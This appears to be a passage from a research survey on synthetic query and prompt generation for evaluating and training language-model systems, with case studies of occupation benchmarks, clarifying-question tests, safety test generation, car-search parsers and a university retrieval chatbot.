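Yu and colleagues had people select from ChatGPT's suggestions. Newer systems leave more of this work to models. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built to train search models. A language model reads each document and proposes attributes for queries about it, such as how specific they should be. On a sample of documents, a second model call checks whether the proposals fit the document, don't repeat each other and would vary the queries in useful ways. Its feedback then goes into the instructions for the full run.

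Planning queries from a list of things to ask about as well as the attributes improved search results by 1.3%. Adapting the query-writing instructions to the task improved them by 4.0%. In a separate comparison, a search model trained on the generated queries did slightly better than one trained on real queries from Bing's logs, averaging 42.87 out of 100 versus 42.18 on a varied collection of search tests. As with the news articles, training data can be useful without mirroring what users type.

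These checks make the attributes relevant and varied, but they don't show how common each value is among real users. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) gets that information from real examples. A model compares small groups of examples and notes their similarities and differences. It merges its notes into one list of attributes and labels every example with them. A program then estimates how often the attributes occur together and draws new combinations from that estimate, which avoids the error of drawing each attribute separately.

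Triaridis and colleagues tested the method on weather reports whose true attributes they knew. GPT-5-mini wrote the reports from real 2016 weather records for ten cities, and the method recovered the attributes almost exactly. They then generated new reports and compared the weather in them with the 2017 records. With a simple prompt, the reports covered 21% of the real combinations of conditions, and their JS divergence from the real distribution was 0.484. Giving the model all the earlier reports raised coverage only to 24%. With the new method, coverage rose to 68% and the divergence fell to 0.203. Even combinations drawn from the true 2016 records covered only 83% and had a divergence of 0.166, partly because the weather changed between the two years.

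The weather reports were an easy case, because a model had written them from a short list of attributes. The method also needs a collection of real examples. A team that has not yet launched its product could use one from a similar product, but the shares would describe the other product's users.

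## Evaluation prompts built from occupations, tasks and levels of detail

A team with no logs, not even from a similar product, can take user attributes from an official list. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) did this on a very large scale in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* to test chatbots on every kind of work in the US economy, including work for which hardly anyone uses AI yet.

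Their list is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, such as a restaurant host's task of receiving and recording reservations. It also groups similar tasks from different occupations into 2,087 work activities, such as "Maintain medical records".

The researchers first searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for real queries and found at least 50 suitable ones for each of 143 activities, or 6.9% of all activities. They estimated that a search costing 300 times as much would have raised this to at most 38.6%, so they needed a generator to cover every activity.

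### How an invented interview produces a prompt

When Wan and colleagues simply asked a model for queries, it mostly rephrased the task description. For the restaurant host, a query might be "Help me receive and record dining reservations." The description mentions no particular restaurant, bookings or problem, so a model given only this description has little to add.

Their pipeline supplies the missing circumstances:

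1. A model invents a worker, with an employer, a job title and years of experience.
2. GPT-5-mini plays this worker in an interview. The interviewer asks for a prompt that saved the worker time on the task and specifies how much time, starting at 90–100%.
3. GPT-5.2, a more capable model, checks whether someone in that occupation would do what the prompt describes, and whether the prompt is answerable, meaning that it contains all the information a chatbot needs.
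4. If the prompt fails either check, the pipeline asks for one that saved less time, and so on until a prompt passes. The saving can go as low as 1%. If nothing passes, the pipeline starts again.

The interviewer asks for a prompt the worker has already used, and a prompt that saved someone hours must have included the material to work on. This probably explains why the framing gives richer results, though Wan and colleagues did not test the invented worker, the interview and the time saving separately.

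The target saving starts high so that each prompt covers as much of the task as possible. However, the model may ignore practical limits to justify a large saving. For example, the restaurant host might claim that one prompt handled a whole evening's reservations. The checks should reject this because a chatbot can't answer the restaurant's phone. At a lower saving, the host might paste in 14 bookings and ask for a seating plan.

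The time saving resembles the health assistant's information-completeness attribute, but it controls how much of the task the worker hands over. A prompt for a small part of a task must still contain every fact needed for that part, though a lower time saving makes this easier because a smaller job needs fewer facts. The pipeline keeps only the first prompt that passes, so it doesn't produce a range of prompts from sparse to detailed for each task.

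### What the benchmarks measured

Wan and colleagues built 226 benchmarks of 50 queries each. Of these, 143 used real queries, with one benchmark per activity, and the other 83 used generated queries covering 40 activities and 43 occupations. Ten models, mostly from 2025, answered the queries, and a judge model rated each answer against one from OpenAI's o3-mini. Of the benchmarks with real queries, 37 had a clear winner, which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 35 cases.

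The researchers had both real and generated queries for 20 activities. The rank correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.67, where 1 means the models rank in the same order in both and 0 means the orders are unrelated. With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 means a model's rank typically differs by about two places between the two sets.

The generated occupation benchmarks also gave an approximate ranking, with an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from people who do the jobs. Wan and colleagues say their queries cost less than $1,000 to generate, and they roughly estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000.

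However, generated benchmarks for different activities agreed more closely, at 0.86, than generated and real benchmarks for the same activity did. The ranking seems to depend more on whether a model wrote the queries than on the kind of work they concern. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each benchmark has only 50 queries. Comparing two separate samples of real queries for the same activity would show how much of it is noise.

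The comparison covers only the rankings, not the wording, length or completeness of the prompts. The real queries were also filtered to remove homework, jokes and requests that a model could not answer from the context provided. Incomplete requests were therefore largely missing from both sets of prompts, and the correlation can't show what difference they would make.

Wan and colleagues also used the generated prompts to estimate how much time chatbots could save. A model again plays a worker, divides a task into steps, reads a generated prompt and a chatbot's answer, and estimates how much time the answer would save on each step. In one example, writing pseudocode takes a programmer 45 minutes, and the model estimates that the chatbot would save 25 of them. Nobody timed real workers, but from the model's estimates the researchers conclude that in 46.6% of occupations, chatbots could save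 at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks.

### Averages over tasks and averages over users

Of the tasks with an estimated saving of at least a quarter, 79.4% had little or no recorded use on Anthropic's Claude. Actual use is concentrated in far fewer kinds of work. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US jobs, according to the June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs.

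Use is even more uneven across individual tasks. In *Learning curves*, the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on Claude.ai in February, and 33% of traffic from developers who connect Claude to their own software. An average that counts all 18,796 tasks equally gives any ten of them about 0.05% of the total weight.

Such an average estimates how well a model would do on a task drawn at random from the database. It doesn't estimate how well the model serves a random user or worker, because a task that millions of people do every day counts as much as one that a few people do once a year. It also leaves out requests unrelated to work. According to Anthropic, personal use makes up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

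The choice of weights can decide which model comes first, as with the two versions of the health assistant. Suppose Model A scores 90% on computer and mathematical work and 60% on everything else, while Model B scores 75% and 65%. These scores are invented, but the table uses the shares given above.

| Weights | Share of computer and mathematical work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use | 30% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
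| US jobs | 4% | 61.2% | 65.4% |

A is ahead whenever computer and mathematical work makes up more than a quarter of the total. A software company and a hospital could therefore correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

Current use isn't always the right target for tests. Wan and colleagues argue that tests should include work for which people don't yet use AI, since the results could help employers decide whether to adopt it. Claude's users may also differ from those of other chatbots. Separate scores for each task are more useful than one average, because a buyer can weight them to suit its own work.

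Even the 143 benchmarks made from real queries don't match how people use AI models. They cover activities that make up 31.3% of the Claude use that Wan and colleagues could classify, and they omit the two most common activities, improving software and tutoring students.

### Incomplete requests and the answerability check

Zhang, Bao and colleagues found in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) that more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. An answerability check is meant to remove exactly these requests. How many it removes in practice depends on how strictly the checking model judges them, since a chatbot can produce some answer to almost anything.

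Zhang and colleagues also filtered about 100,000 real queries to get complete ones for a benchmark, and kept only 5%. The rejected queries were not all incomplete, because the first filters removed 88% of the original queries for reasons such as length, unsafe content or dependence on an earlier message. About half of the remaining 12% had too little detail for the benchmark, and some of those may have been simple questions that needed no more.

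The researchers then removed information from complete queries to make vague versions. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a clarifying question on fewer than 11% of the vague queries. Two people who saw the complete and vague versions of a sample of queries thought all of the vaguest ones warranted a question.

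The table shows three variants of Qwen3.5-27B. Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the final answer fits the complete request, with penalties for omissions and unsupported assumptions.

| Variant | Asks, complete queries | Asks, vaguest queries | Coverage, complete | Coverage, vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Instructed to ask questions | 42.8% | 47.2% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
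| Trained to ask when needed | 5.2% | 91.2% | 0.74 | 0.67 |

A test with only complete queries would score the standard model at 0.58 and miss the drop to 0.38. It would also hide the main benefit of the training, because both the standard and trained models rarely ask questions when a query is complete. The simulated user in this experiment cooperatively answered every relevant question, so the trained model would probably gain less with real people.

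In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search many documents and write a report with citations. They removed details from benchmark queries, such as the period of interest, technical terms or the criteria for a comparison. The resulting reports met the original need less well, but the cited sources supported their claims about as often as with the full queries, so checking the citations alone would not have revealed the problem.

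Wen and colleagues chose what to remove by studying how three junior researchers used such an agent over two weeks. In 203 conversations, the researchers rephrased their first query after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the final query contained information that the first lacked. These counts don't measure how common incomplete queries are overall, because people are more likely to rephrase a query that has failed.

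Removing details is also a practical way to restore incomplete requests to a generated set. The developer keeps the answerability check, then deletes known facts from some of the accepted prompts, so a grader knows what the system should ask about. Wen and colleagues tested whether such prompts are realistic by rewriting the researchers' final queries and pairing each rewrite with the real first query. GPT-4o identified the rewrite 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o may be a weak judge. Developers also still need data from real users to set the shares of complete and incomplete queries.

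Some requests can't pass the check no matter how much the user explains. Nearly half of the students' questions in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) needed live data or a refusal.

Anyone who filters real logs can measure how the filter changes them. *RealClawBench* (2026) compares sessions between developers and AI agents before and after filtering, and finds Jensen-Shannon divergences below 0.05 bits for the type of task, the number of user turns, the tools available and the number of tool calls. These measures don't include how complete the requests are, so a filter could remove most of the incomplete requests and still leave all four almost unchanged.

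### Safety tests built from topics and sources

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines attributes to find unsafe behavior rather than to cover jobs. Its pipeline divides a sensitive subject into three levels of topics. A language model proposes the first two levels, and experts correct them. A second model, trained on 2,576 examples from experts, adds the most specific level. For cultural representation, for example, one path runs from heritage to cooking to recipes.

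A model with access to Google Search looks for published research on each topic and extracts the occupations, demographic groups and countries affected. A template then combines the topic, the group and a use case, such as seeking advice, and a model writes queries to fit. The template has no attribute for information completeness. For the medical and self-harm tests, the published search prompt contains only a request for three groups of people likely to ask about a topic, with no requirement for a source document, so these queries may be less grounded in evidence than the general design suggests.

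Rashid and colleagues gave the queries to four unnamed models and had another model rate the answers. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four models.

| Source of queries | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Generic prompt | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, two levels of topics | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels of topics | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The third level of topics raised the failure rate in both domains. The advantage of NodeSyn's queries over human-written ones varied widely by model. On self-harm, one model failed about five times as often with NodeSyn's queries as with human-written ones (9.9% versus 1.9%). On medical advice, another model failed about equally often with both (32.3% versus 31.8%).

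A medical answer fails only if it doesn't say that the chatbot isn't a medical professional or can't give medical advice. With such a disclaimer, it passes even if it recommends a specific dose. Under the generic prompt, the generator had to demand a diagnosis or treatment and try to get around safety rules, and such blatant requests probably lead to more disclaimers. Many of NodeSyn's failures came from topics such as malpractice liability, where a chatbot could reasonably answer without a disclaimer. NodeSyn's higher failure rate may partly reflect a different kind of question rather than more dangerous answers.

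Three safety classifiers classified only 0.6% to 4.2% of the answers to NodeSyn's self-harm queries as unsafe. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the classifiers miss subtle harm. Another possible reason is that their own rating was stricter, since an answer could be rated risky for leaving out sources of help.

Human reviewers judged all the medical queries and 98% of the self-harm queries they reviewed to be relevant to the domain. The researchers also checked 700 of the automatic ratings and found errors in 8.6%. They did not compare the queries with real chatbot traffic, so the failure rates don't measure how often users would receive an unsafe answer. Even the human-written self-harm set came from research on social-media forums, where people write to each other rather than to a chatbot.

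## Car-search queries written under nine persona prompts

Wan and colleagues compared the model rankings from generated and real queries, but not the queries themselves. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) compared the text itself in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*. They had six language models write 118,098 searches for Autotrader UK, a large online car marketplace, and trained small models on these searches. They also compared the searches with 1,214 queries from nine annotators, who received university credits, and 15,304 queries typed by the site's users.

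Autotrader wants buyers to be able to type what they are looking for instead of setting filters. This requires a parser, a model that turns a typed query into search settings such as a maximum price. Training one requires thousands of queries paired with the right settings. A marketplace with a filter page has many recorded settings but few typed queries, so the researchers took settings from real filter searches and had language models write a query for each.

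The researchers call each group of settings a search intent. The intents used about six of the 47 possible fields on average. Some fields need a direction as well as a value, since £10,000 could be a minimum or a maximum price. In a typed query, the direction usually comes from words such as "under", "from" and "within", which the researchers call operator words.

### Four attributes and nine prompts

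The plain prompt contained only the intent and a general instruction to write a faithful query. The other prompts added one or more of four attributes, with values that a program drew at random:

| Attribute | What the program drew | What it added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | A high, low or neutral level for each of five traits | Up to five short cues about tone, such as hedging or politeness |
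| Adjectives | One of eight kinds, such as looks, price or luxury | Usually five optional words, such as "sleek" and "sporty" |
| Syntax | One of six forms, such as a noun phrase, keywords or a question | A short instruction and two example queries |
| UK demographics | One of 111 postcode areas | A place name and 3 to 15 facts about people who live there |

The adjectives came from tests in which shoppers asked for "reliable" or "decent" cars, qualities that no search field covers. For most kinds of adjective, the generator had to leave the word out if it didn't fit the intent. The syntax forms came from *The Linguistic Structure of English Web-Search Queries* (Barr, Jones and Regelson, 2008), which found that about 70% of a sample of Yahoo searches were noun phrases. The Autotrader prompts specified a noun phrase without verbs 40% of the time and bare keywords 22% of the time.

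Personality, adjectives and syntax can each be included or left out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts, including the plain one with none of them. For each of these attributes, four pairs of prompts differ only in that attribute. Demographics had a separate ninth prompt, because the researchers thought that combining so many facts with the other attributes would overload the generator. Each model wrote queries for the same intents under all nine prompts, so the intents can't explain differences between prompts. Different models received different intents, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

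The example queries below share one intent, a Volvo XC40 SUV from 2018 or later, with no price or location specified. The demographic query comes from the study, and the others are invented.

| Prompt | Query |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Volvo XC40 SUV from 2018 or newer" |
| Personality (anxious) | "I'm not really sure, but maybe a Volvo XC40 SUV, 2018 or newer?" |
| Adjectives (vague) | "decent Volvo XC40 SUV, 2018 or newer" |
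| Syntax (keywords) | "Volvo XC40 SUV 2018" |
| UK demographics | "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster" |

The keyword query leaves it unclear whether a 2021 car would be acceptable. The demographic query adds a price preference and a location that were not in the intent.

### How people wrote their queries

The annotators wrote 1,058 of the queries to match a card describing a shopper's situation, with the required settings listed beside it. For the other 156, they wrote whatever query they liked and then set the filters on Autotrader's website themselves. The real traffic is a month of queries from the site's new beta search box. The researchers removed any that contained personal data.

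| | Generated | Annotated | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 17.6 words | 14.3 words | 4.8 words |
| Median length | 15 words | 12 words | 3 words |
| Two words or fewer | 0.9% | 0.4% | 47.3% |
| Contain an operator word | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Contain "I", "my" or similar | 15% | 59% | 5% |
| Average number of settings, on 23 comparable fields | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Typical real queries include "BMW 330i", "electric corsa" and "LHD" (left-hand drive). Although people wrote the annotated queries, these are much closer in length to the generated queries than to the real ones. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but smaller gap at Airbnb. Before launching a search box, the company asked survey participants what they would type and used their answers as examples for its generator. The answers averaged 7.2 words, compared with 4.4 for real users' queries,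 and 15.6% of the answers had one or two words, compared with 34.9% of the real queries.

Much of the extra length in the generated car searches probably comes from the intents, which were taken from settings on the filter page. Adding a setting there takes only a click, so people can select more settings than they would type. The generator had to express every one, about twice as many as real users typed. The researchers also gave common intents less weight to reduce duplicates, which may have removed many simple searches for a make and model.

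Style instructions can't do much about this. With syntax as the only attribute, queries averaged 15.7 words, slightly more than the 15.3 under the plain prompt. Adding syntax to prompts that included other attributes did shorten queries, by up to about four words.

### Parser accuracy

For each prompt, the researchers trained a parser on 10,910 of the resulting queries and tested it on the annotated queries. A setting counted as correct only if its field and value both matched. Precision is the share of the parser's settings that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct settings that the parser finds. F1 combines the two into one score, here out of 100.

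| Other attributes in the prompt | F1 without personality | F1 with personality | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.98 | 77.99 | 2.01 |
| Adjectives | 77.70 | 79.40 | 1.70 |
| Syntax | 76.91 | 79.05 | 2.14 |
| Adjectives and syntax | 78.55 | 79.62 | 1.08 |

The main effect of personality is 1.73 points, the average of the four gains. The main effects of adjectives and syntax, calculated the same way, are 1.34 and 0.76 points. All three are larger than chance would explain. The gain from adjectives was almost entirely in precision, where the plain parser was weaker because it tended to add settings the annotators hadn't intended.

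The gains overlap, so adding a third attribute to the other two helps less than adding it to the plain prompt. The full combination scored highest, but its 0.22-point lead over personality plus adjectives could be due to chance, as could its lead over a parser trained on an equal mix of all nine prompts, which scored 79.36. Demographics alone scored 79.19.

These scores mostly reflect the queries that annotators wrote from cards, which make up 87% of the test. The nine parsers scored between 79.6 and 83.2 on those queries, but only 51.7 to 55.2 on the 156 free-form queries. Part of the drop comes from ambiguity, since two annotators who chose settings for the same free-form queries agreed only moderately, with an F1 of 0.67 out of 1. Still, a team that looked only at the combined score would expect the parser to handle free-form queries much better than it does.

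Personality also helped on the free-form queries, by 1.9 to 2.6 points in three of the four comparisons. The gain in the fourth was an inconclusive 0.2 points. The benefit therefore isn't limited to the style that the cards encouraged.

Ventirozos and colleagues did not measure accuracy on real Autotrader queries, for which they had only settings produced by the site's search engine, not settings chosen by people. It is therefore unknown which of the nine prompts trains the best parser for the site's users.

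### Distance from real traffic

To measure how close the generated queries were to real ones, the researchers converted each query to an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. If each embedding is pictured as an arrow of fixed length, similar queries have arrows pointing in similar directions, and a set of queries forms a bundle of arrows.

The researchers described each bundle by fitting a von Mises–Fisher distribution to it. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, explain that this distribution has two parameters, an average direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. The density in direction $x$ is

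$$f(x) \propto e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot x}$$

It is highest along $\mu$, and the larger $\kappa$ is, the more tightly the arrows bunch around that direction.

The distance between two sets is a symmetric version of the KL divergence between their fitted distributions. It grows when the sets point in different directions or when one is more concentrated than the other. Unlike JS divergence, it has no upper limit, and values are comparable only when they share a reference set. One direction and one concentration are also a crude summary of thousands of queries, so a mixture of two-word lookups and long sentences could look much like a set of medium-length queries.

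The table shows distances from real traffic, where lower is closer.

| Other attributes in the prompt | Without syntax | With syntax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 902.2 | 841.5 | −60.7 |
| Personality | 927.1 | 821.6 | −105.5 |
| Adjectives | 945.0 | 830.9 | −114.1 |
| Personality and adjectives | 928.7 | 812.5 | −116.1 |

Syntax was the only attribute that moved queries closer to real traffic in all four comparisons. Personality moved them further away when added to the plain prompt, but closer in the other three comparisons. Adjectives moved them closer only when the prompt also included syntax. With demographics alone, the distance from real traffic was 894.1, slightly less than with the plain prompt.

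A distance of 812.5 is hard to judge without knowing the distance between two samples of real traffic, but simple counts suggest that it isn't close. Syntax instructions lowered the share of queries with an operator word only from about 92% to 88%, while the share in real traffic is 17%.

### How the reference set changes the answer

A team without labeled queries can't measure F1, so it would be useful if this distance could predict which prompt trains the best parser. Ventirozos and colleagues ranked the nine prompts by distance and by F1 and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller distance always came with a higher F1.

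| Reference set | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|
| Queries written from cards | −0.917 |
| All annotated queries | −0.800 |
| Free-form annotated queries | −0.417 |
| Real traffic | −0.350 |

The distance predicts accuracy very well when the reference is the queries written from cards. But those queries make up most of the test, so this result mainly shows that a parser does better when its training queries resemble its test queries. When the reference is real traffic, the correlation is weak, and with only nine prompts it could easily be due to chance.

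Realistic training queries may still be useful despite the weak correlation. The correlation is between closeness to real traffic and accuracy on the annotators' queries, which are three times as long as real queries and over ten times as likely to be in the first person. If the researchers had tested the parsers on real traffic, the prompts with syntax might have ranked higher.

The researchers conclude that the distance works as a substitute for F1 when the reference matches the test queries. The free-form queries support this less strongly. The correlation was only −0.500 even when they served as both the reference and the test, though 156 queries give an imprecise estimate.

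The free-form queries were a better substitute for real traffic in judging realism than the queries written from cards. Ranking the nine prompts by closeness to the free-form queries gave almost the same order as ranking them by closeness to real traffic, while using the card-based queries gave a noticeably different order. A team collecting queries before launch should therefore let people write what they want, not only give them a list of settings to express.

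### Diversity scores and accuracy

The researchers also measured how varied the wording was under each prompt, using Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU-4. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that haven't appeared before. Self-BLEU-4 measures how much the queries in a set repeat each other's phrases.

The four prompts with syntax produced the most varied wording by both scores, but syntax alone gave the second-lowest F1. Personality barely changed either score when added to the plain prompt, yet it had the largest main effect on accuracy. A team using these scores to choose a single attribute would have picked syntax, which improved accuracy the least. However, the prompt with all three attributes had both the best average Self-BLEU-4 and the highest F1.

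Personality may help by giving the parser more phrasings of each setting, a benefit the scores largely don't measure. With it, the generator varies how it expresses the same settings but keeps the operator words. In a sample of 100,000 words, queries from the plain prompt contained 1,799 different words, while those from the personality prompt contained 2,582.

How a prompt affected variety also depended on the generator. Compared with the plain prompt, the prompt with all three attributes made Gemini 3.1 Pro's queries much less repetitive (Self-BLEU-4 fell from 0.591 to 0.368). GPT-5.4's score hardly changed (0.662 to 0.654), and Qwen3's queries became more repetitive (0.524 to 0.645).

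### Queries that every parser missed

To look for unfaithful queries, the researchers ran 30 parsers, three for each of the nine prompts and three for the mixture, on 9,000 generated queries held out of training. All 30 parsers failed to recover the exact intent of 927 queries. Three language models then judged whether each of these queries was faithful to its intent, and a majority labeled 345 (37%) unfaithful.

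The 37% applies only to the queries that every parser got wrong, because the judges saw no others. A query that omits or reverses a setting is more likely to end up in that group, so the figure can't be extended to all the generated queries. The 345 unfaithful queries make up 3.8% of the 9,000, but the overall rate could be higher because nobody checked the other 8,073. The parsers may have handled some unfaithful queries correctly. For example, if a generator regularly omits the same setting, a parser trained on its queries may learn to fill it in.

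The numbers for each prompt need similar care. Each contributed about 1,000 of the 9,000 queries.

| Prompt | Missed by every parser | Labeled unfaithful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73 | 23 | 32% |
| Personality | 85 | 24 | 28% |
| Adjectives | 72 | 24 | 33% |
| Personality and adjectives | 82 | 30 | 37% |
| UK demographics | 129 | 48 | 37% |
| Syntax | 127 | 48 | 38% |
| Adjectives and syntax | 116 | 46 | 40% |
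| Personality and syntax | 120 | 50 | 42% |
| All three | 123 | 52 | 42% |

Personality has the lowest share, but it produced about as many unfaithful queries as the plain prompt did. Its share is lower because more of its faithful queries were too hard for the parsers. The pattern is clearer in the counts. Each prompt with syntax produced 46 to 52 unfaithful queries and demographics produced 48, while the rest produced 23 to 30 each.

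One of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 of the 927 queries without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed with the majority of judges on 72. The researcher then reviewed 16 cases in which all three judges had disagreed with the first verdict, and changed the verdict in 11. This raised agreement to 83, but the review covered only disagreements, so it was very unlikely to lower the figure.

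After the corrections, the researcher considered 25 of the 100 queries unfaithful, while the judges had flagged 40. The judges caught 24 of the 25 but also flagged 16 faithful queries. They are useful for finding suspicious queries but overstate how many are unfaithful. If the sample is typical, the true share of unfaithful queries among the 927 is closer to 25% than to 37%, though the 25% figure rests on one person's judgment.

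A query can also count as faithful but make a poor training example. The judges' instructions allowed "Japanese car" as a way to express an intent for a Honda, but no parser could reliably recover "Honda" from it.

### Lost operator words

The most common fault was a missing setting. When the judges labeled a query unfaithful, they mentioned something missing in 57% of their explanations, something added in 16% and a reversed direction in 7%. In one reversal, a minimum price of £500 became "under £500".

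Syntax instructions seem to cause many of the omissions. Noun phrases and keyword queries tend to leave out words such as "under", "within", "from" and "lowest", which give the direction of the setting. Among the queries that every parser missed, the judges labeled 43% of the noun phrases and 42% of the keyword queries unfaithful. The share was 26% for nouns followed by a prepositional phrase, which keep such words, but there were only 35 of these queries.

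Leaving out operator words makes the queries more realistic, since real users omit them most of the time, but it can also lose part of the intent the generator was given. In the Volvo example, the parser would learn that "2018" means "2018 or later". Some users may mean that, but others may want a car from 2018 only.

The conflict arises partly from asking for short queries from long intents. "Volvo XC40" is both realistic and faithful if the intent contains only the make and model. Drawing more intents with one or two settings might therefore produce shorter queries without losing information, but Ventirozos and colleagues did not test this.

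### A persona's home town in the query

The query about Doncaster shows a different fault, which the researchers call persona leakage. Under the demographic prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes copied the invented person's town and price preference into a query whose intent included neither. The instruction to write a query that reflected the person's background and priorities encouraged this to some extent.

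The query includes a 30-mile radius around Doncaster, but the settings paired with it contain no location. Training on many pairs with this kind of leakage could teach a parser to ignore locations. In a test set, the same mismatch would penalize a parser for correctly setting the location.

Personas can also make models worse at following other instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. Each task included requirements that a program could check, such as an exact number of sentences. Assigning a role lowered the share of responses that met all the requirements by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model, and longer responses didn't explain the drop.

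Ji and colleagues tested models that answered users' requests, so the drop may differ for models that write queries. The Autotrader results suggest that the type of persona matters. The personality prompt described only a manner of writing and produced about as many unfaithful queries as the plain prompt. The demographic prompt included a place, habits and preferences that could end up in the query, and produced twice as many.

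### The effect of a longer prompt

Adding an attribute also makes the prompt longer, and the researchers did not test a prompt with the same amount of unrelated text. The gain from personality could therefore come from the traits, from the extra instructions about wording, or from the prompt's added length. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind, comparing reminders of a trading agent's goals with regulatory boilerplate of the same length.

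Ventirozos and colleagues cite *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) as evidence that length could matter. In that experiment, detailed personas did not make creative writing noticeably more varied than shortened ones, such as "a PR manager" without the details of the person's expertise. This suggests that adding detail to a persona has little effect on variety, but it doesn't settle the question for car searches, because Kambhatla and colleagues controlled the length of the responses, not the prompts, and did not train a parser.

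The syntax prompts have a similar problem. Each included two handwritten car searches as examples, so the generated queries may have become more like real traffic because the generator copied the examples' style rather than because it followed the grammatical instruction.

Each full set of instructions still improved accuracy on the annotated queries, but the comparisons can't show which part of the instructions was responsible. A developer who shortens the personality prompt or replaces its traits would therefore need to measure the gain again.

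## Search systems tested on generated and on real questions

Ventirozos and colleagues could not measure their parsers' accuracy on real Autotrader queries, but document search researchers have tested the same search systems on both generated and real questions. These comparisons show directly how much the choice of questions affects a system's measured performance.

Several of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages in a document collection and a language model writes an answer from them. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense search, or search by meaning, converts the question and every passage into embeddings and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It can match "dropping out" with a page about withdrawal from studies, though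 the two share no important word. Hybrid search runs both and merges their rankings. Hit@5 is the share of questions for which the right document is among the first five results. It measures only the search, so a system can find the right document and still write a wrong answer.

### A university chatbot and its students

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik tested a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and paperwork at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs, using Google's Gemini Notebook with its default settings. They also asked students in a survey before the launch what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and got 322 different questions from 89 people.

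One generated question reads "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
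| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the three most-needed sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single source has the answer | 0% | 49% |

The JS divergence between the two sets of topic shares is 0.203 bits. To test whether the difference in set size could explain this, Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the number of student questions they could match to a source. The topic shares in these samples diverged by only about 0.016 bits from those of the full generated set, so size explains very little of the divergence.

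The number of questions explains part of the difference in sources, since larger samples of generated questions drew on more sources and only the full set drew on all 165. But the students' questions were also far more concentrated. The academic calendar page was the right source for 25.3% of the student questions that had one, while no page accounted for more than 5.5% of the generated questions.

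### Choosing a search method for the chatbot

Kucia and Gawlik compared dense search in ChromaDB, dense search in Qdrant, and hybrid search in Qdrant. The student scores cover the 165 questions with a source.

| Search method | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 s |
| Dense, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 s |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 s |

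A team with only the generated questions would have chosen hybrid search. On the student questions, hybrid search found the right source 87 times, compared with 90 for dense search in the same database. Kucia and Gawlik call this a reversal of the ranking, but a difference of three questions is closer to a tie. Hybrid search leads by one question when only the first result counts, and the sample is too small to rule out that it helps slightly.

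The effect on search time is clearer. Hybrid search took 1.7 times as long as dense search in the same database. It took eight times as long as dense search in ChromaDB, but that comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the database.

Keyword search has more to match in a long question. A model that is given the page when it writes a question is also likely to reuse the page's words, which students don't know. This would explain why adding keyword search helped only with the generated questions.

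Differences in set size and topic do not explain the drop in Hit@5. Across the 1,000 samples of 165 generated questions, hybrid search averaged 0.896 and never scored below 0.824. Student questions had lower scores than generated ones in six of the seven largest shared topics, so reweighting the generated questions to match the students' topics would not have closed the gap.

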